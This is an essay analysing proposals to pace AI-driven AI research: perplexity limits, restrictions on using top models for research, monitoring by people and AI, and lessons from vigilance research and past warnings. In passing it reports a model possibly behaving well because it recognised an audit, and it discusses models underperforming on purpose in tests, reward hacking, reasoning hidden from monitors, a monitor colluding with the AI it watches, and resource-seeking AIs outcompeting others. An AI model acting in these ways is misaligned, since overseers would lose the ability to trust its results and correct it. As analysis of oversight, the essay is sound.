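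Auditors would notice a missing letter. Kaplan worries more about ordinary technical choices, such as how a developer adjusts the size of the training steps near the end of pretraining, or whether the model also trains for something other than predicting the next token. These choices can raise the measured loss while hardly affecting the finished model. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so making it worse costs the company almost nothing, and an auditor would struggle to prove intent. Making a finished model look weak on a broad set of ability tests is harder, because the company has to sell a worse product or lie.

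Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, as Davidmanheim warns. Researchers can solve this by measuring loss per character instead and testing every company's models on the same text.

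Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A flaw in one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. He also found that Anthropic's larger models behaved better. In an automated audit of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

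On the other hand, models with lower perplexity are harder to monitor because they can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve as well. He may be right about how these two effects balance out, though he works for a company that a badly designed perplexity limit would hurt first.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress if nobody cheated, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve their pace. Anthropic was already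 improving its models about twice as fast as before, so halving that would return it to roughly its old pace. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would surely put more money into everything else, which Ivanov's figures don't allow for.

Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They also worry about overhang, meaning progress that developers have discovered but are not yet allowed to use. Companies could use all of it at once when the limit ends, as in Christiano's example of a lifted ban, and anyone who stole the methods could use them sooner. They still favour the limit, provided a competent third party applies it, because the time gained is valuable and governments can lift a limit gradually. They would like it much more if it also restricted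 research on better pretraining methods.

### Limits on AI doing the research

People fear AI improving AI with nobody in control, and perplexity and compute both measure this only indirectly. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) writes that two other questions deserve at least as much attention: how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Several proposals try to directly limit AI's work on new models.

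The simplest proposal comes from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai. Under his rule, the lab with the top model must not use it for frontier research. The lab could still sell the model and study its safety, and its competitors could still use their own models for research. A company would no longer gain a compounding advantage from being first. This should reduce the temptation to race, and it also weakens the usual excuse for racing.

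The rule's effect depends on the distance between first and second place. If the leader is a year ahead, it cannot use its best model for research for up to a year. If the second company is two months behind, it will have an equally capable model in two months and may use that model for research until it becomes the top one. The leading companies are usually no more than a few months apart, so research would continue with AI that is only slightly weaker. A lab could also try to stay in second place or withhold its test results. To enforce the rule, someone would have to rank unreleased models and read the logs of research clusters to see which models were running there. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could do this, but a government would have to give them the right to enter and the power to impose penalties.

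Fist and Khan would rather move resources than leave a model idle. If pacing ever becomes necessary, they would first have experts identify the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. The government would then give companies incentives to shift chips and staff away from that work. Some of these resources would go to wider use of AI, including specialised scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Others would go to making AI safer or society more resilient, for example by finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Overall innovation would not have to slow down, because the same chips could help other fields.

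The plan does not call for any of this yet. For now, it recommends that the US government prepare by taking steps that would do little harm if the risk turned out to be small. These include learning how much AI research the companies have automated, hiring people who understand it, developing ways to verify what AI chips are doing, and making international cooperation possible. These recommendations are a more detailed version of what the July letter asked for.

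Moving chips from research to other work is quick to undo, which is both a strength and a weakness. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips doing automated research and shifts 8,000 of them to customers. If the limit ends or the company breaks it, those chips can return within hours, multiplying the computing power for automated research by five. Larsen and colleagues call this a compute overhang. Inspectors would need to monitor continuously, because a visit every six months would miss most of a fast takeoff. They would also have to judge whether a project to make AI find software flaws is safety work or work that makes AI better at hacking, and it may well be both.

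One of the seven goals in Fist and Khan's article is to extend America's lead in AI, so that the country has more time to manage the risks. A reader found a contradiction in this, because American companies would presumably extend the lead by improving their best models faster, perhaps with the same automated research that the plan might later restrict. The goal makes more sense if the lead comes from keeping chips and secrets away from rivals, which slows them without speeding up the leader.

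According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add direct measures of finished models' abilities, their skill at evading monitors, how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Evaluators inside each company would test unreleased models, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to allow. Each new model would also go through a waiting period before it helped with research. This combination is harder to game than any one number, but more numbers leave more room for argument. If perplexity falls below a warning level while the other measures look fine, a company that wants to continue will rely on the others. Tests of finished models also depend on assumption 5, because a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose.

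### The case against pacing

Opponents of pacing usually start with the harm that delay would cause. Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If AI is going to find treatments that prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay published online by Keep The Future Human, Aguirre accepts that slower cures are a real downside, but argues that people can wait until superintelligence is safe and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas rushing could end in disaster. About 60 million people die each year, less than 1% of the world's population, so "almost everyone" is fair for a delay of a year or two, but over twenty years more than a billion people would miss out.

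A million lives is one in 8,000 of the people now alive, so on a simple count of lives, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. People who think the chance is several per cent will find that threshold easy to meet. Sceptics can reply that nobody can measure such a small change, and that a delay might raise the risk if a careless developer used it to get ahead. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether pacing would work, though some of it is about how much cures are worth.

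Pacing could also concentrate power. Whoever can switch off the world's AI chips could use that power against companies, political opponents and other countries. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several governors, which protects against one rogue official or government but not against all of them acting together. Limits that the leading companies help to write may also protect those companies from competition by newcomers, who have less money for auditors and lawyers.

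Unlimited progress has a similar problem. Fist and Khan point out that companies already seem to use their best models for weeks or months before the public gets them. If progress becomes three times as fast, a two-month delay in release leaves the public as far behind as a six-month delay does now. A company could use this advantage for hacking, persuasion or making money. Pacing would shift some of this power from companies to the governments that supervise them, which is an improvement only where people can hold those governments to account.

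Cheating is a harder problem, because a limit makes it more rewarding. Without a limit, a developer that works a little harder than its rivals might gain a month or two. If everyone else stops for a year, a developer that secretly continues gains the whole year, and more if it also obtains methods that the others discovered but did not use. The honest developers lose most when the limit is strict and the checks are weak. If inspectors can detect and stop a secret project within two months, its owner gains at most two months. This is a good reason to develop verification before agreeing on a strict limit, as the signers of the July letter wanted.

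The evidence for restricting anyone is also incomplete. Fist and Khan themselves say it is still unclear how automation affects the speed of AI progress, and that Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the sudden fall in OpenAI's perplexity have since strengthened the evidence. Ivanov got much the same results with code as with ordinary web text, which makes Ord's worry about the test data less serious. But METR also found that OpenAI's scores on the capability index had not accelerated nearly as much as its perplexity, according to 机器之心. Nobody knows which perplexity is dangerous, so the first limit would be partly a guess. It could delay useful models needlessly if it is too strict, or give people false confidence if it is too loose.

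Fist and Khan worry that if governments wait for certainty, a serious accident might frighten politicians into passing whatever law is at hand. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would hold back medical research as well as dangerous research. Certainty may also come too late. In the growth example with r equal to 2, a company that saw the first sign after the fourth doubling would have only six weeks left once it was sure, which is far too little time to draft an international agreement.

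## Whether people keep watching and act on what they see

Even a throttle that covers every developer lowers the risk of a runaway only if someone is watching the measurements and is willing to use the throttle. Watching takes money and attention every day but may be useful only once, and it looks more wasteful with each month that nothing happens. Using the throttle is harder still, because the people who can slow the research down are usually the ones who gain most from its speed. A society that manages both for ten years can still face a catastrophe if it lapses in the eleventh. People may therefore fail to use a working throttle because their attention is elsewhere when they need it.

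This objection covers four different failures:

- **Not looking.** Before July 2026 Anthropic checked only a sample of its test records, and it found its own models' break-ins only after OpenAI had reported one.
- **Looking without understanding.** The Chernobyl operators knew the rule about control rods but thought it was there to keep the power even.
- **Understanding without agreeing.** METR and Anthropic's staff both knew the company's data well and disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.
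- **Agreeing without acting.** The Soviet design engineer accepted that the rods had a fault, promised changes and never made them.

A louder alarm helps people who aren't looking, but it does nothing for people who already agree and still don't act.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small regular steps and had to report the rare double steps. According to the book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for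 the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the decline usually came in the first 15 minutes.

Watchers often become less willing to report a signal once they have learned that signals are rare, even though they can still tell a signal from a non-signal as well as before. Suppose a reading is 20 times as likely when AI research is running away as when it isn't. If a watcher starts out thinking a runaway is 50% likely, the reading raises the chance to 95%. After years without a runaway, the watcher may think the chance in any given month is one in a thousand, and the same reading then raises it to only 2%. There will be no runaway in about 98 of 100 such cases, but reporting the reading is still the better choice if missing a runaway is more than about fifty times as bad as a false alarm.

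Mackworth's experiments support the objection only modestly. A computer can compare AI models' rate of improvement this month with last month's and sound an alarm if it rises, so nobody has to watch a dial for two hours. Mackworth also found that shorter shifts, breaks and feedback all help people detect signals. People who train with frequent signals still detect more of them after the signals become rare, so a company could hold regular drills.

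Even with an alarm, somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). But operators don't watch equipment closely when it has worked well for years. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and cockpits, where a computer runs the process and a person stands by to take over. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, although taking over in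 an emergency requires more skill than usual.

AI companies are moving towards the same arrangement. Today's researchers learned to judge experiments by running them, but their successors may have spent their whole careers approving experiments that AI ran.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Much the same would happen if research ideas became harder to find and AI compensated, because the overall pace of research would look normal.

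Her remedies depend on how fast the process fails and how much is lost by stopping it. If shutting down is simple and little is lost, the system should do it automatically. If failure takes only seconds, only an automatic response will work, and if no reliable one exists and the harm from failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, a cluster of AI chips can shut down with only a loss of time and money for the company, so AI research is one of the easier cases, at least technically. It should be possible to make stopping the default, as Yudkowsky did with his improvements counter.

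Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology. The technology had become faster and more reliable, but Bainbridge's ironies remained. Cloud computing had also added a new one by making computing so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures, which sometimes made their systems less dependable.

### Checking the work of coding agents

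Programmers who use AI agents already do a version of what a monitor of automated research would do. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

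The programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 silent faults with a usable result. In 79% of the cases where they missed a fault, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The lower figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so it could easily be too low. If the pattern is real, the summer's break-ins may have made AI companies more alert, but a few quiet months could undo much of the effect.

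After the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had actually performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Some of the improvement may come from practice, but a company could give its staff similar feedback by planting known faults in the work they review and telling them afterwards what they missed.

Adding reviewers would help less with faults that are hard to fix. Two independent reviewers who each had a 39% chance of fixing a fault would both fail only 37% of the time. But participants fixed the hardest fault only 8% of the time, and five independent reviewers with that chance would all fail about two-thirds of the time. The faults that matter most in AI research may well be this hard to fix, especially if an AI is trying to hide them.

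These were small laboratory tasks, and nobody's job depended on the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about their real work. Agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file. These actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the finished code. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew about security incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

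The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and some of the volunteers may not have been human. Wu and colleagues excluded five submissions from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models, and another with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". They also cite usage records in which experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it approve more actions automatically but interrupted it more often. Those users may be saving their attention for the moments that matter, which is sensible if they can recognise those moments.

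Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a Microsoft Research study, people used a new interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### The missing fire alarm

People in groups also wait for each other to act. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups, but only three of eight groups did. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time. Each student looked calm while checking how the others were reacting,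 so each saw calm people.

Yudkowsky used this experiment in a 2017 essay to explain what a fire alarm is for. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicted that advanced AI would never have such an alarm. There would be plenty of warning signs, but people could argue about every one until it was too late.

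He thinks experts would not settle the argument, because a technology seems far away to anyone who doesn't yet know how to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he ran one in Chicago.

Events in 2026 support part of this prediction. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the assumptions, so there is still much room for disagreement. However, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken about slowing down, and more than a thousand employees have asked for the means to do it. Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publicly mocking such worries until the end, but embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle to acting on them.

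A company can try to supply the missing alarm by fixing a threshold in advance, so that everyone agrees beforehand what a certain number will mean. This works only if they also agree on the measurement. Anthropic's threshold lies well inside the range of METR's estimates, so AI researchers could disagree about whether it has been crossed, and it can't yet serve as their alarm. A cruder signal that nobody can dispute might work better, such as the date on which a company first lets AI train a new model without human approval.

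Yudkowsky also argued that an organisation careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will not suddenly become competent after the next warning. This is a reasonable default assumption, but the nuclear industry did learn from Chernobyl, and the reactors of that type that still run are safer as a result. Other warnings have led to action without a disaster on that scale.

### Covid, ozone and gene splicing

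Christiano expected the world to be going crazy before the most powerful AI arrived, and thought everyone would probably be alarmed. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people were alarmed about Covid too, but regulators still worked at a leisurely pace, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had mostly supplied themselves. He thought Christiano was imagining that other people, once frightened, would do what Christiano would do.

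The comparison with Covid is less one-sided than Yudkowsky made it sound. Governments acted on a huge scale, closing schools and businesses for months, and regulators approved the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But alarm alone did not lead governments to the measures he thought most useful, and many fell back on what their laws and institutions were already set up to do. If the same happens with AI, frightened politicians may well ban something, but they will use a throttle on automated research only if somebody has already built one and explained it to them.

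The best-known warning that worked was about the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software had marked the readings as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

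Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The treaty required countries to cut CFCs by about half by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a near-total ban. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The ozone treaty was easier to enforce because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs. The most advanced AI chips also come mostly from a few large companies. But CFC makers could sell substitutes, and nobody has a substitute for faster AI research. The treaty also took 13 years from the first warning. An effort that slow would be no use against a takeoff that lasts two years, though it might be enough for one that lasts twenty.

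Biologists acted faster when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed on safety rules. No law forced them and no accident had happened. This is the closer parallel to a throttle, because the researchers restrained themselves in response to an argument. But they gave up much less than an AI company would, because the pause affected only some experiments, lasted months, and came before the biotechnology industry existed.

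These cases show that people sometimes act on warnings. They suggest that people do so when the request is specific, comes early enough and doesn't require them to give up too much.

### The United States in autumn 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late-September survey of 2,140 American adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important priority, with similar shares in both parties.

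Telling a pollster that something is important takes no effort, and about as many people gave the same priority to protecting workers. Americans are less divided about slowing AI down than about whom to trust to do it, and those who want a slowdown have no obvious party to vote for. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. His tone changed over the autumn. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". According to the Washington Examiner, on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the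 director of national intelligence. In November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, but two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Going from "hoax" to a task force in three weeks shows that a government can start paying attention quickly, but not that it will act in time. A task force may be the first step towards action or a way of putting it off, and so far nothing obliges a developer to slow down.

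Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October the company attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

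The researchers give a different account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they followed the working norms of the time. They worry that those norms are shifting and that former colleagues are now afraid to do what used to be a normal part of working there.

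NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the employees also worried that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, and that OpenAI denied this. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI could have had a good reason for the firings that it can't discuss, or it could have used a minor breach as a pretext.

What the remaining staff believe affects monitoring almost as much as the truth does, because outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees. Suppose three people know about a worrying result, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The evaluator then has a 66% chance of hearing about it. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance drops to 14%.

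The dismissals did not silence everyone. People at or close to OpenAI still spoke to Axios in November, but anonymously, and an anonymous remark to a reporter is a poor replacement for a technical conversation with METR. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the evaluators' access.

Of the four failures, not looking is the least evident in national politics in 2026. Voters, companies and the president have all been talking about the speed of AI. The dispute between Trump and those who want a slowdown looks more like understanding without agreeing, since he gives China's progress more weight than they do. Among the public, agreeing without acting is more common. Large majorities want human control of AI, but no law yet limits how fast AI may improve AI. The OpenAI dispute could leave outsiders unable to look because they have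 lost access.

Better measurements might persuade some of the people who disagree about how fast AI is improving, but someone who fears China more than a runaway intelligence explosion could accept every figure METR has published and still oppose a slowdown.

### Staying alert for decades

A slow takeoff gives people more time to respond but also requires them to stay alert for longer. Some writers on AI risk argue that ordinary people could lose out within a few decades even if the takeoff is slow and fairly friendly. They grant that the first advanced AIs treat people well, that defences keep up with attacks, and that the Earth has special protection. But AI systems will still differ in how strongly they seek resources, and those that seek more will tend to get more and copy themselves more. After many generations, most AIs may descend from those that sought the most, and a slight fondness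 for humans might not survive the competition.

This can happen quickly. Suppose most AIs grow their resources by 50% each year, while a greedier group starts with 1% of everything and doubles its resources each year. The greedier group will own half of everything after 16 years. To prevent this, people or friendly AIs have to stop it early and then keep it from starting again.

People need to stay alert even if they don't try to design the whole future now, because muddling through also depends on noticing problems and correcting them. There are good reasons not to attempt such a design. Nobody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could have planned for electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet, and a detailed plan might have made things worse. A permanent guard strong enough to stop every greedy AI could also oppress everyone else.

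Small yearly risks add up over such a long time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the people responsible stop watching, or fail to act, just when an AI could start a runaway. The chance of at least one such lapse is then about 33% over 40 years (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) and 63% over 100 years. To keep the total below 5% over 40 years, the yearly chance would have to be less than about one in 780.

The 1% is invented, but it isn't outlandish. The comparable figure for nuclear reactors worldwide is about 2% a year, and nuclear power is one of the most closely watched industries. However, the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, and the risk from reactors has changed over time.

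If the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the chance of a fatal lapse is about 9% over 40 years and never reaches 10%. If the yearly risk instead grows by 5% a year, because people become complacent or AI becomes harder to restrain, the chance over 40 years is about 71%. The exact starting risk therefore matters less than whether safeguards improve faster than the danger grows. If safeguards improve steadily, much of the total risk comes in the early years, so extra care does the most good then.

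AI can also do some of the monitoring. Boredom doesn't degrade its work after half an hour, and it can read every log instead of a sample. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of AI-written code becomes a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. It concludes that agents should review the code instead, since they can serve every purpose of human review more cheaply and much faster. This is plausible for ordinary software, where a company can measure how many faults get through. In AI research, it would also remove one of the slow human steps that currently limit how fast the loop can run.

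Suppose an AI monitor catches 90 of every 100 faults, and people catch 39% of the rest, the same share of silent faults they caught in the laboratory. About six faults get through. If the monitor stops working and nobody notices, 61 get through, and probably more if people have come to rely on it. A monitor built from the same kind of model as the AI it watches may also have the same blind spots, or even help it hide something.

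Bainbridge suggested putting alarms on the alarms and making automatic systems fail obviously. An AI company could regularly test its monitor with planted faults and have the research stop automatically if the monitor misses them or stops reporting. People could then be distracted for a month without putting anyone in danger, as long as they found out why the research had stopped before restarting it.
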